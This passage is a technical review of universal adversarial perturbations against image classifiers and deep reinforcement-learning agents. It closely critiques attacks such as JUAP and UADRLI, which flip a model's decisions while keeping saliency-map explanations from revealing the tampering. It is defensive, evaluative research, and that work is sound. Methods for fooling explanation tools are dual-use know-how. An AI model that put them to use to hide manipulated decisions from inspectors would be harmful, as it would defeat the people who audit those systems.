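The gradient map of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ highlights whichever coordinate is larger, and one fixed change can flip it at many different points. For example, the shift $v = (-0.01, +0.01)$ turns (1.01, 1.00) into (1.00, 1.01), which flips the map from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and it does the same at (5.01, 5.00). Since $v$ lowers the gap $x_1 - x_2$ by 0.02, it flips the map for every input whose gap lies between 0 and 0.02, and it never changes the output by more than 0.01. If a flipped map counts as a success, the fooling rate is the share of inputs in that band, which would be 10% if gaps were spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1. Inputs with a negative gap move further from the point where the map switches, so flipping them takes the opposite shift, $-v$.

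The band can be much wider when a unit sums more pixels. If a unit sums $n$ pixels with weights of equal size, an attacker's small changes can move the sum in proportion to $n$, while the sum's natural variation from frame to frame grows only with $\sqrt{n}$ if the pixels vary independently. The share of inputs in the band can therefore grow with $\sqrt{n}$, much as larger images are easier to attack individually. Real pixels do not vary independently, so this is only a rough guide. A network's map also depends on thousands of units, and a universal attack has to flip many of them on many inputs with the same shift.

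### Building the perturbation one image at a time

An attack on a classifier's label has to cross a decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build a universal perturbation by collecting small steps across this boundary:

1. Start with $v = 0$ and a set of training images.
2. Take an image $x_i$. If adding $v$ already changes its label, go on to the next image.
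3. Otherwise, find the shortest extra step that changes the label, and add it to $v$:

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)$$

4. If $v$ now exceeds the perturbation budget, replace it with the nearest vector that does not.
5. Repeat the passes through the images until the fooling rate on them reaches the chosen target.

Finding the exact shortest step that changes a deep network's decision is too hard, so a method called DeepFool approximates it. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest decision boundary and repeats. A step that fools the network on one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, which is a reason to make several passes over the images.

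A network can have several different universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images into five different orders, they got five perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to one another, with normalized inner products of at most 0.1. The attack also needs little data. A perturbation computed from 500 images changed the GoogLeNet classifier's label for more than 30% of unseen images, even though those 500 images covered at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most of the relabeled images received one of a few "dominant" labels, which the algorithm found without anyone choosing them. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of pixel space.

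### Shared directions and shared curves

For any image $x$, let $r(x)$ be the shortest perturbation that changes its label. It is perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point where it crosses. A random vector in $d$ dimensions has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any particular direction, so it needs a length of about $\sqrt{d}\,\|r(x)\|$ to cross the same boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. Each image has roughly 150,000 pixel values, which implies that $r(x)$ has a length of only about 50. Their universal perturbation had a length of 2,000, about forty times the length of a perturbation made for one image and about a tenth of the length a random one would need. At that length, the universal perturbation fooled the CaffeNet classifier on 85% of images, while random vectors fooled it on 10%.

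If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as long as a random one. To test this, the researchers computed $r(x)$ for many images, scaled each vector to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of the matrix show how many independent directions are needed to describe its columns. They fell off much faster than for random vectors, so a small set of directions accounts for most of the boundaries. A random vector drawn from the 100 most important directions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images. The shared subspace therefore explains a good part of the effect, and the rest comes from the algorithm's choice of a good direction within it.

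Singular values ignore signs, but the sign matters here. In a linear classifier with two classes, every $r(x)$ lies along the same line, yet adding a fixed $v$ pushes one class towards the boundary and the other away from it, as in the max example. Having many classes probably helps the attacker, because one $v$ can push almost every image towards a dominant label, failing only on images that already have that label.

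*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) gives another explanation, based on curvature. Suppose the boundary is at distance $r$ straight ahead of an image. If the boundary is flat, moving the image sideways never brings it closer. If it bends towards the image with curvature $\kappa$, its distance after a sideways move of length $t$ is roughly $r - \kappa t^2/2$, so a move of about $\sqrt{2r/\kappa}$ crosses it. Moving the same distance in the opposite direction also works, so the signs no longer have to agree. The paper proves that small universal perturbations exist when the boundaries near many images bend this way along the same directions. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that different images largely share these directions. According to the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), most of a universal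 perturbation's energy lies in these shared, highly curved directions.

These accounts describe the direction of a universal perturbation but not what it looks like. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, magnified universal perturbations aimed at particular classes and could make out birds, cat and dog heads, and the outlines of cars. The patches that looked most like the target class also fooled the classifier most often when used alone. Universal perturbations still had some effect after the researchers shifted them across the image, whereas perturbations made for a single image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. These results suggest that a classifier responds to a universal perturbation as it would to a faint extra object in the image.

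A universal perturbation may depend more on the particular network than its recognizable content suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because those computed for one network also fooled other networks, on 39% to 74% of images. But Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations carried over to a new network less often than perturbations made for single images. They also trained classifiers on images whose only clue to the assigned label was a perturbation, then tested them on ordinary images from ten classes. Classifiers trained with single-image perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, while those trained with universal ones reached 23.2%, with chance at 10%. An attacker who needs one perturbation to work on every image seems to be limited to a small part of what the network is sensitive to.

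### Universal perturbations that also control the map

If a universal perturbation acts like an extra object, a saliency map might reveal it. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, by Ning, Dai and colleagues, observes that ordinary universal perturbations visibly change a classifier's maps. Their attack, JUAP, tries to change the label while keeping the clean image's map.

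They train a second network, the generator, instead of adding up steps image by image. Its encoder compresses an image of random noise, and its decoder turns the result into a perturbation. They then scale the perturbation to fit the same budget Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, a Euclidean length of 2,000. Each new noise image gives a different perturbation, which is meant to work on all images.

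The generator learns from two losses. The classifier loss $\mathcal{L}_{c}$ is the logarithm of the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and a wrong label, usually the class that the classifier considered least likely for the clean image. It falls as that class becomes more probable. The map loss $\mathcal{L}_{m}$ is the Euclidean distance between the maps of the perturbed and clean images. The total is

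$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{\mathcal{L}_{c},\, \delta\} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{m}$$

with $\delta = -0.8$ and $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.003, depending on the kind of map. While $\mathcal{L}_c$ is above $\delta$, training works on both aims. Once it falls below, the first term is constant and has no gradient, so training works only on the map until the classifier loss rises again. Ning and colleagues added the threshold because the two aims conflict.

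For a single image, a classifier loss of −0.8 means the chosen wrong class has a probability of about 64%. This is hard for one perturbation to achieve when the chosen class, the least likely one, varies between images, so training with this loss may seldom have reached the threshold. Ning and colleagues also tried a loss that only lowers the probability of the true class. With that loss, −0.8 corresponds to a true-class probability of 11%, which is easier to reach. For CAM on a ResNet-18 classifier, the second loss raised the fooling rate from 80.4% to 89.6% and left the map overlap unchanged.

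The JUAP attack was tested on three datasets: ImageNet (10,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing), 5,863 chest X-rays of children labelled as pneumonia or normal, and Intel's image classification dataset (about 25,000 pictures in six classes). It fooled a DenseNet-121 classifier on 76% to 78% of ImageNet images, 76% to 84% of X-rays and 45% to 54% of Intel pictures. These rates were close to those of universal attacks that don't take the explanation map into account.

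The table shows the IoU between the maps of the clean and perturbed images for DenseNet-121. The generative attack also uses a generator, but one trained without a map loss. The JUAP figures are for the better of two generator designs.

| Dataset and map | Ordinary universal attack | Generative universal attack | JUAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CAM | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
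| ImageNet, RTS | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| X-rays, CAM | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| X-rays, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| X-rays, RTS | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Intel, CAM | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Intel, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Intel, RTS | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

JUAP has the highest overlap in every row, but it beats the better of the other two attacks by only 0.02 to 0.13. An IoU of 0.63 means two highlighted regions of equal size share about 77% of their area, compared with 68% for the ordinary universal perturbation. For RTS maps of X-rays, the share rises from 84% to 92%. Ning and colleagues describe the maps as perceptually indistinguishable from the clean ones, which may be fair for the X-rays but is hard to accept for an IoU of 0.51. However, someone who inspects a deployed system usually has no clean map to compare against, so even a partly changed map may not arouse suspicion.

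Using one perturbation for all images works less well than making a separate one for each. A version of the method that made a separate perturbation for each image fooled DenseNet-121 on every ImageNet image, with an IoU of 0.66 for Grad-CAM. The universal version fooled it on about 78% of images, with an IoU of 0.51. Requiring a specific wrong label also made concealment harder, lowering the IoU for CAM on ResNet-18 from 0.65 to 0.53.

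Ning and colleagues left out plain gradient maps because they considered them not clear enough. This is a significant gap for anyone interested in agents, because gradient maps were the hardest to steer in Zhang and colleagues' joint attack, and Huai and colleagues used only gradient-based maps on their Atari agents. Ning and colleagues also claim to be the first to study universal perturbations that attack both a classifier and its explanations, but Subramanya and colleagues had already trained a single patch on many images to do this, and Huai and colleagues had posed the problem for agents in 2020.

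### When the perturbation changes what the agent sees next

A successful attack also changes which frames the agent receives next. Suppose an attacker fits a perturbation to frames recorded from a Pong agent playing normally. Once the attack makes the agent miss the ball, the paddle may end up in places that a competent player rarely visits, and the perturbation may not work there. An attacker who also wants to control the saliency map has to do so on these unfamiliar frames.

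Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Attack*, address this difficulty for agents that navigate indoor scenes by camera. They treat the perturbation $\delta$ as part of the environment, so that the agent always receives $s + \delta$ in place of $s$. The attacker's aim is then to minimize the return $J_\delta(\pi)$ that the agent collects under this disturbance, rather than to change as many actions as possible. They prove that its gradient is

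$$\nabla_\delta J_\delta(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\,s \sim d_\delta^\pi,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s+\delta)}\left[Q_\delta^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\delta \log \pi(a \mid s+\delta)\right]$$

Here $d_\delta^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the agent visits while under attack, and $Q_\delta^\pi$ is the Q-value of an action if the attack continues afterwards. A plain universal attack uses states from clean episodes and lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action in each, weighting every state equally. The formula instead requires states from episodes under attack and gives more weight to actions that lead to a high return.

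Reward UAP (for "universal adversarial perturbation") starts with $\delta = 0$. At each step, it runs new episodes with the current $\delta$, estimates the Q-values from the rewards that followed each action, and moves $\delta$ against the gradient. It scales $\delta$ to the permitted length only at the end, so the earlier episodes may reflect a stronger or weaker perturbation than the final one. A variant called Trajectory UAP requires only a record of whether the agent reached its goal. It ignores failed episodes, so it learns nothing if the agent never succeeds.

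They tested both methods in Habitat, a simulator in which an agent has up to 500 actions to reach a given point. The agents used either a colour camera or a depth sensor. They computed each perturbation from five episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached its goal.

| Sensor and set of scenes | No attack | Plain universal attack | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
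|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Habitat-test | 52 | 13 | 16 | 5 |
| Colour, Gibson | 83 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour, MP3D | 51 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Depth, Habitat-test | 93 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Depth, Gibson | 92 | 44 | 9 | 5 |
| Depth, MP3D | 80 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The evidence for these methods is mixed, although Ying and colleagues present the results as a clear win. The plain attack already reduced success to 5% or less in three of the six settings, which left little room for improvement. The large gain was on Gibson with the depth sensor, but there was no gain on Habitat-test with the same sensor.

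Using 15 episodes instead of five helped Reward UAP on Habitat-test. It reduced the depth agent's success to 16%, compared with 49% for the plain attack and 47% for Trajectory UAP. The plain attack did not benefit from the additional clean episodes. Trajectory UAP hardly improved either, although it collected its episodes under attack, as Reward UAP did. Fitting the perturbation to the states the agent reaches under attack was therefore not enough in this test, and the detailed reward information seems to have mattered too. All of these attacks target the agent's actions and ignore its saliency maps.

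### Directions shared across states and games

Atari agents can be vulnerable even when the attacker has looked at only one frame. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, explains why with a simple linear agent. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for an environment of this kind.) The agent has a weight vector $w_a$ for each action and picks the action with the largest score $w_a^\top s$. If an attacker adds $\varepsilon w_b$ to every state, the score of action $b$ rises by $\varepsilon\|w_b\|^2$. Provided the weight vectors are not too similar, every other score rises by at most a fraction $\alpha < 1$ of that. Action $b$ therefore gains at least

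$$\varepsilon\,(1-\alpha)\,\|w_b\|^2$$

on all the others, whatever the state. If the best action's lead over $b$ is never larger than this, the agent always chooses $b$. This harms the agent if $b$ is a bad choice in enough states.

Korkmaz tested whether deep networks behave similarly by taking a random state from one episode, computing a small perturbation that changed the agent's action there, and adding that perturbation to every state in a different episode. In another test, the perturbation came from a different game. The agents were Double DQNs, a variant of the deep Q-network. The table shows the damage over ten episodes on a scale where 0 is the agent's normal score and 1 is the score from choosing the worst action every time. All perturbations for a given game have the same Euclidean length. The adversarial ones come from an elastic-net method, which favours changes concentrated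 in fewer pixels.

| Game | Gaussian noise | New perturbation for each state | One perturbation, same game | One perturbation, another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

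In most of these games, one fixed perturbation did at least as much damage as a new one for each state. With a classifier, a perturbation made for the image at hand should always have the advantage. In JamesBond, the separate perturbations pushed the agent towards a different action in every state, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which prevented it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck in a state where almost any other action would have freed it. About 71% of the changed actions in that game became the same action, much like the dominant labels of a classifier. A universal attacker can therefore benefit from the way an agent's mistakes affect its later observations.

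The results depend heavily on how the attacker computes the perturbation. With the Carlini-Wagner method, another standard attack, a single perturbation from the same game scored only 0.12 in BankHeist and 0.02 in JamesBond, hardly different from noise. Perturbations from another game scored below 0.05 in three of the six games. Gaussian noise is a weak comparison for the elastic-net attack, because the noise covers the whole frame while the attack changes only a few pixels. Random changes to equally few pixels would better test whether the attack relies on a special direction or just on large local changes.

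Korkmaz concludes that agents learn the same fragile features from different games, and even under different training methods. Perturbations computed for ordinary agents did damage of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong to adversarially trained agents. This shows that a perturbation can carry over, but it does not establish that the two kinds of agent have, in the paper's words, "the exact same" sensitive directions. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) found that the main sensitive directions of adversarially trained agents were concentrated in different parts of the screen from those of ordinary agents.

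The experiments also give some evidence that the perturbation changes which states the agent visits. Korkmaz recorded what the agent would have done at each step of an attacked episode if it had received the clean frame. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, the mix of these actions was similar to that in a normal episode. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, the mix was very different, which suggests that the agent had reached different kinds of states.

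The 2024 work measures more directly how stable the shared direction is. For each state in a set of episodes, Korkmaz computes the gradient along which the agent's preference for its current action weakens fastest. The first principal component of these gradients is the direction that best represents them. A score from 0 to 1 then measures how well the direction from one set of episodes fits the gradients from another, relative to the best possible direction. Between two sets of clean episodes, the score was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. When one set came from an agent under attack, the score fell, depending on the attack, to 0.69–0.95 in Freeway, 0.17–0.34 in BankHeist, 0.16–0.54 in RoadRunner and 0.04–0.34 in Pong.

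A direction fitted to clean play may therefore match the agent's weaknesses poorly once an attack begins. The scores are only indirect evidence of this, because they measure how well the direction from attacked episodes fits clean ones, while an attacker needs a direction from clean episodes that fits attacked ones. The attacks also used a separate perturbation for each state, and some of the drop may come from the altered pixels rather than from new situations in the game. An agent with a low score can still be vulnerable. Pong had the least stable direction of the four games, yet a perturbation computed from a single Pong frame made the agent play as badly as possible.

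## The universal attack on explanations of Atari agents

Huai and colleagues designed an attack that changes some of an agent's actions and keeps the saliency map from showing why. It leaves the final score roughly unchanged, because a Pong agent that suddenly lost every point would invite an investigation. They call the attack UADRLI, short for "universal adversarial attack against DRL interpretations" (DRL is deep reinforcement learning). The attacker prepares one perturbation $\delta$ in advance and decides at each time step whether to apply it.

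They give several reasons for not reusing an attack on image classifiers unchanged. Computing a new perturbation for every frame of a long episode takes a lot of computation, and the attacker would have to query the agent during play. A single wrong move can also change the rest of the episode, so an attacker who treats each frame separately may ruin the agent's result and get noticed. In practice, the attacker may also control only part of the image, such as the corner that holds a digital watermark. In their motivating example, someone alters a sepsis patient's record at one point in the treatment, the model recommends the wrong step, and the explanation gives the doctor a wrong reason for it. All their experiments, however, are on Atari games.

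### What the attacker can do

The attack happens after training. The attacker knows the agent's parameters but cannot change them, and can only alter the observations as they pass from the environment to the agent.

The mask $M$ is a grid with a 1 for every pixel the attacker may change and a 0 for every other pixel. The switch $k_t$ is 1 if the attacker strikes at time step $t$ and 0 if not. The agent receives

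$$\tilde{s}_t = (1 - k_t M) \odot s_t + k_t M \odot \delta$$

When $k_t = 0$, this is the clean frame $s_t$. When $k_t = 1$, the pixels outside the mask keep their values and the pixels inside it take the values in $\delta$.

Huai and colleagues require $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$, which is supposed to make the change imperceptible. They also require the agent's preferred action to change at every attacked step:

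$$\arg\max_a \pi(s_t, a) \neq \arg\max_a \pi(\tilde{s}_t, a) \quad \text{whenever } k_t = 1$$

Any wrong action will do.

### The full objective

Within these limits, the attacker chooses $\delta$ and all the switches together to solve

$$\min_{\delta,\,k_0,\ldots,k_T}\; \big(R_{\text{attacked}} - R_{\text{clean}}\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{t=0}^{T} \exp\big(I(\tilde{s}_t, \tilde{a}_t; \pi) \odot M\big) - \lambda_2 \sum_{t=0}^{T} k_t$$

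The two returns are the expected discounted rewards over the episode with and without the attack. $I$ is the saliency map for $\tilde{a}_t$, the action the agent takes on the altered frame, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms.

The first term keeps the agent's return close to normal. Because of the square, it also penalizes attacks that improve the agent's play.

The last term rewards the attacker for every attacked step. Without it, the attacker could minimise the first term by leaving every switch at zero. Suppose every attacked step reduces the agent's return by the same amount, $d$. Ignoring saliency, $n$ attacked steps contribute $n^2d^2 - \lambda_2 n$ to the objective, which is lowest at $n = \lambda_2 / (2d^2)$. If each attacked step reduced the return by ten times as much, the best number of attacked steps would be a hundred times smaller. The objective therefore favours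 attacking when the agent's choice of action hardly affects its return.

The middle term concerns explanations. Multiplying by $M$ keeps the saliency scores inside the mask and sets the others to zero, and the exponential heavily penalizes high scores. (The printed formula omits the sum over pixels that would turn the resulting grid into a single number.) In a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, a score of 0.1 everywhere raises the term's value by about 42 compared with a blank patch. A single pixel with a score of 5 raises it by about 147, although the total saliency is 5 rather than 40. The term therefore penalizes concentrated saliency more than faint saliency spread across the patch, which suits an attacker who wants people to look elsewhere.

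This term suits some maps better than others, though. Scores in a plain gradient map can be negative, and the term is lower for a pixel with a score of −5 than for one with a score of 0, although the output depends on the −5 pixel as strongly as on a pixel with +5. Minimizing the term could therefore make the corner strongly negative instead of blank, and the corner would then appear important in a display of absolute values. The Jacobian map, which Huai and colleagues used for this attack, avoids the problem by taking absolute values.

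A second difficulty is that software usually rescales a map to its brightest pixel before displaying it. Dividing every score by ten therefore lowers the term but leaves the picture unchanged. This could easily happen with a gradient map of the policy's output. For a softmax policy with two actions, the gradient is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is about 25 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. An attack that makes the agent very sure of the wrong action would then lower the term without hiding anything. When Subramanya and colleagues hid patches from Grad-CAM, they minimized the patch's share of the whole map, which doesn't change when every score shrinks by the same factor.

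### Solving the problem in two steps

There are $2^{1000}$ ways to set the switches in a 1,000-step episode, and the best $\delta$ depends on which one the attacker picks. Huai and colleagues therefore split the problem in two.

In the first step, the attacker records an episode in which the agent plays normally, applies $\delta$ to every frame, and solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{T+1} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Big[\pi(\tilde{s}_t, a_t) + \lambda_1 \exp\big(I(\tilde{s}_t, \tilde{a}_t; \pi) \odot M\big)\Big]$$

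The first part is the average score the policy gives to $a_t$, the action the agent originally took. For an actor-critic agent, this score is a probability. The second part is the saliency term from the full objective, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ in the experiments. The attack uses projected gradient descent.

In the second step, the attacker computes the variance of the Q-values across the available actions in each state:

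$$\text{Var}(Q(s_t)) = \frac{1}{|A|-1} \sum_{i=1}^{|A|} \Big(Q(s_t, a_i) - \bar{Q}(s_t)\Big)^2$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{Q}$ is their average Q-value. The attacker attacks at the steps where the variance is lowest. If three actions have Q-values of 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, the variance is 0.0001, and the worst choice lowers expected return by only 0.02. With Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the variance is 1, and a wrong choice can lower it by 2. The paper supports this rule with a lemma and adds two theorems that bound the attack's effect on return. An attacker cannot rank the steps of an episode that is still in progress, so the rule needs a variance cutoff set from earlier play, as well as access to the Q-values.

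The split makes the problem manageable, but it drops or weakens much of what the full objective asked for.

| Aim in the full problem | What the two-step method does |
|---|---|
| Keep the return near its clean value | Picks low-variance steps and never optimizes the return |
| Lower the saliency inside the mask | Lowers it on average over a recorded clean episode |
| Attack as many steps as possible | Leaves the number to the attacker, who chose 10% in the experiments |
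| Change the action at every attacked step | Lowers the average score of the original action |
| Keep $\delta$ within the budget | Keeps this limit |

The fourth row matters most. Suppose an agent has two actions and gives its original choice a probability of 0.9 in each of two frames. One candidate perturbation lowers this to 0.55 in both frames, for an average of 0.55, while another lowers it to 0.3 in one frame and leaves it at 0.9 in the other, for an average of 0.6. If their saliency terms are equal, the first step selects the first candidate, even though it changes no actions and the second changes one. An attacker with a copy of the agent could check each frame before perturbing it and skip those where the action would stay the same. The paper does not describe such a check, so some of its "attacked" steps may have left the agent's action unchanged.

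The first step also treats every frame equally, but the attacker later uses only the frames with the lowest variance. Choosing those frames first and fitting $\delta$ to them would use the perturbation budget on the frames that matter to the attack. If $\delta$ is present throughout the fitting, an agent with memory, such as the A3C agent in these experiments, also sees the patch in all the preceding frames during fitting, but in only a few of them during the real attack.

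The low-variance rule probably has one benefit for a perturbation $\delta$ fitted to clean play. If the attacker applies it rarely, and only when a wrong move does little harm, the agent's play is more likely to stay close to the clean play used to fit $\delta$.

It is less clear whether gradient steps could change the saliency map much. These steps need second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. The attacks on image classifiers smoothed or replaced ReLU, but Huai and colleagues do not mention doing so. The DQN in this study uses ReLU layers followed by a linear output, so a tiny change in $\delta$ would not alter a map of its Q-value gradients. A softmax over the outputs, or the memory layer of the A3C agent, would supply some second derivatives, so the saliency term may still have had an effect.

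### The budget does not match the formula

The paper states that the change to a frame is the same size as the perturbation:

$$\|s_t - \tilde{s}_t\|_\infty = \|\delta\|_\infty$$

This would be true if the attacker added $\delta$ to the pixels inside the mask. But the formula replaces those pixels, so pixel $i$ changes by $|\delta_i - s_{t,i}|$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with the budget of 0.12 used in the experiments, replacing a pixel of 0.5 with a value of 0.12 changes it by 0.38, more than three times the budget. Replacing a pixel brighter than 0.24 always exceeds the budget, because no permitted value is within 0.12 of it. The two sides are guaranteed to be equal only if the area under the mask is black.

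There are three ways to read the attack, and they describe quite different things.

Taken literally, the formula covers the corner with a nearly black patch, since no value in $\delta$ can exceed 0.12. A person would notice this at once in a bright scene. The patch also erases that part of the frame, so the agent might change its action because it can no longer see something there, rather than because of the pattern in $\delta$. In Pong, a large patch in the top-left corner could cover both the ball and the opponent's paddle, which is on the left.

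If the attacker adds the perturbation instead, the altered frame is $s_t + M \odot \delta$ and no pixel changes by more than 0.12. This matches the stated budget and the paper's text, where Huai and colleagues repeatedly write of "adding" the perturbation to a frame. They probably intended this, though it contradicts the formula they print and then use in the full objective and the first step of the solution.

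The remaining possibility is to replace the pixels but enforce the budget on the actual change. Each value in $\delta$ would then have to be within 0.12 of the original pixel in every attacked frame. This is impossible if a pixel under the mask varies by more than 0.24 between attacked frames, for example if its brightness changes from 0.2 to 0.8 when a ball passes through. A universal patch of this kind could therefore only cover areas that hardly ever change.

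A limit of 0.12 is high even for an additive perturbation. It equals about 31 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept their universal perturbations within 10, though theirs covered the whole picture. Huai and colleagues say they chose 0.12 to make the effect easier to see and that a much smaller value is possible in practice, but they report no results for smaller values.

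### What the attack did to the return

The experiments used the games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, with agents trained by A3C and DQN. The A3C agents received greyscale frames of 80 × 80 pixels and had a recurrent layer that carries information from one frame to the next. The DQN agents had no such layer and received frames of 84 × 84 pixels.

In the tests that measured return, the attacker controlled a 40 × 40 square in the top-left corner. This square covers 25% of the A3C agents' frame and 23% of the DQN agents', though the paper calls the attacked region small. The attacker attacked at the 10% of steps with the lowest Q-value variance, while the comparison attack, UniAck, used the 10% with the highest. The tests also included a run with no attack.

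Huai and colleagues report that UADRLI left the accumulated reward close to that of the unattacked agent in all three games, while UniAck reduced it the most. They show this as curves, without giving numbers in the text or saying which of the two training methods produced the curves. The horizontal axis runs to 10 million time steps, far more than a single episode, and they don't explain whether these are steps of training or of play. They also describe UniAck once as attacking every time step and twice as attacking only the 10% of steps with the highest variance. The second description is probably right, since it is more specific and appears twice. If UniAck did attack every step, the comparison would partly measure the effect of attacking ten times as often.

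UniAck lowered the reward, which is some evidence that its perturbation changes the agent's actions, because it could not have lowered the reward without changing any. UADRLI's near-normal return is harder to interpret. The attack could have caused many harmless mistakes, as intended, or hardly any mistakes at all. The paper does not report how often the agent's action changed at the attacked steps, which is needed to tell these apart.

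### The evidence about explanations

The evidence that the universal attack misleads a saliency map is a single frame of Pong. Huai and colleagues show the frame before and after the attack, along with the Jacobian map of the attacked frame. After the attack, the paddle goes the wrong way, and the map does not highlight the patch in the corner.

For this picture they used a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, a quarter of the area of the patch in the tests of return. The smaller patch is more impressive because it covers only about 6% of the frame. But the evidence about return and the evidence about explanations now come from different perturbations, and they never show a changed action, a misleading map and a normal return with the same patch. They also don't report whether the frame was among the 10% with the lowest variance. If it wasn't, UADRLI would not have perturbed it.

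One success is weak evidence of how often an attack succeeds. Even if the researchers had picked the frame at random, one success in one attempt would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate as low as 5%. A frame chosen to illustrate an attack is even weaker evidence.

It is also unclear whether the attack caused the dark corner. The paper shows no map of the clean frame, and the corner of a Pong screen may well be dark in most maps. Greydanus and colleagues, who used a different kind of map, found most of the colour on the agent's paddle or the ball. If the corner is nearly always dark, its darkness under attack is informative only when compared with a patch that does show up. Subramanya and colleagues compared their hidden patches with ordinary ones, but the Pong experiment has no ordinary patch.

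Such a comparison is especially important for gradient-based maps, because a gradient can miss a cause even when nobody is trying to hide it. Suppose an agent's preference for moving up is $\min(1, 10p)$, where $p$ is the brightness of one pixel in the patch. Raising $p$ alone from 0 to 0.12 raises the preference from 0 to 1. But the function is flat once $p$ exceeds 0.1, so the gradient at 0.12 is zero and the pixel appears dark on the map. A patch optimized only to change the agent's action could end up in a flat region like this. The saliency term in the objective might then be unnecessary, which would make the attack easier to carry out but would also mean the map was unreliable to begin with.

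In the general formula, the saliency map $I(s_t, a_t; \pi)$ explains a particular action. But Huai and colleagues define the Jacobian map through the derivative of the predicted value of the state, following Wang and colleagues' maps for dueling networks. Such a map shows which pixels affect the agent's expected return, whichever action it takes. If the Pong map is of this kind, it does not explain why the paddle went up. A patch can reverse the ranking of two actions without changing the expected return much, particularly in a low-variance state, where all the actions are worth about the same. An attacker would then not need to alter the map to hide the patch's effect from an inspector.

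The agent's memory might also matter, but the paper does not identify which agent was playing in this frame. If it was the recurrent A3C agent, earlier frames also influenced the action, and a map of the current frame cannot show that a patch affected the agent several frames earlier.

The attack is still plausible. Korkmaz found that a perturbation from a single frame can ruin a Pong agent's play, and the work on image classifiers shows that an attacker can control the output and the map together. But the Pong frame shows only that a changed action and a dark corner can occur together, not how often they do or whether the attack is the reason.

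### What a sufficient test would report

A convincing test would start with the comparisons missing from the Pong picture. Researchers would draw the saliency map for each attacked frame under four conditions.

| Corner of the frame | What the map would reveal |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | How salient the corner normally is |
| Random patch with the same budget | How the map reacts to any disturbance there |
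| Patch fitted only to change the action ($\lambda_1 = 0$) | Whether an ordinary attack is visible |
| Patch fitted with the saliency term | Whether the full attack hides the cause |

If the last two maps look alike, the saliency term has had no effect. As long as it is unclear whether $\delta$ replaces the pixels, a plain dark patch would be a useful fifth condition, because it would separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the corner.

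The most direct measure of concealment is the share of the map's total score inside the mask, compared with the mask's share of the frame. For the 20 × 20 patch on an 80 × 80 frame, an even map would put 6.25% of its score there. Top-k overlap with the clean map would be a useful addition. Huai and colleagues measured top-k overlap for the same paper's poisoning attack, in which the attacker retrains the agent, and averaged it over up to 99 states. They could have evaluated the universal attack in a similar way.

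The main result should be a joint success rate, the percentage of attacked steps at which the action changes and the patch stays below a fixed level of saliency. Separate averages can mislead, because if the action changes on half the frames and the patch stays below that level on half, both might happen together on half the frames or on none. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points requires about 385 independent frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so these would have to come from many episodes, none of which the attacker used to fit $\delta$.

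A changed action should also have a different effect in the game. In the standard Atari interface, Pong has six actions, some of which move the paddle the same way. Switching between two equivalent actions would satisfy the constraint in the objective without affecting the game.

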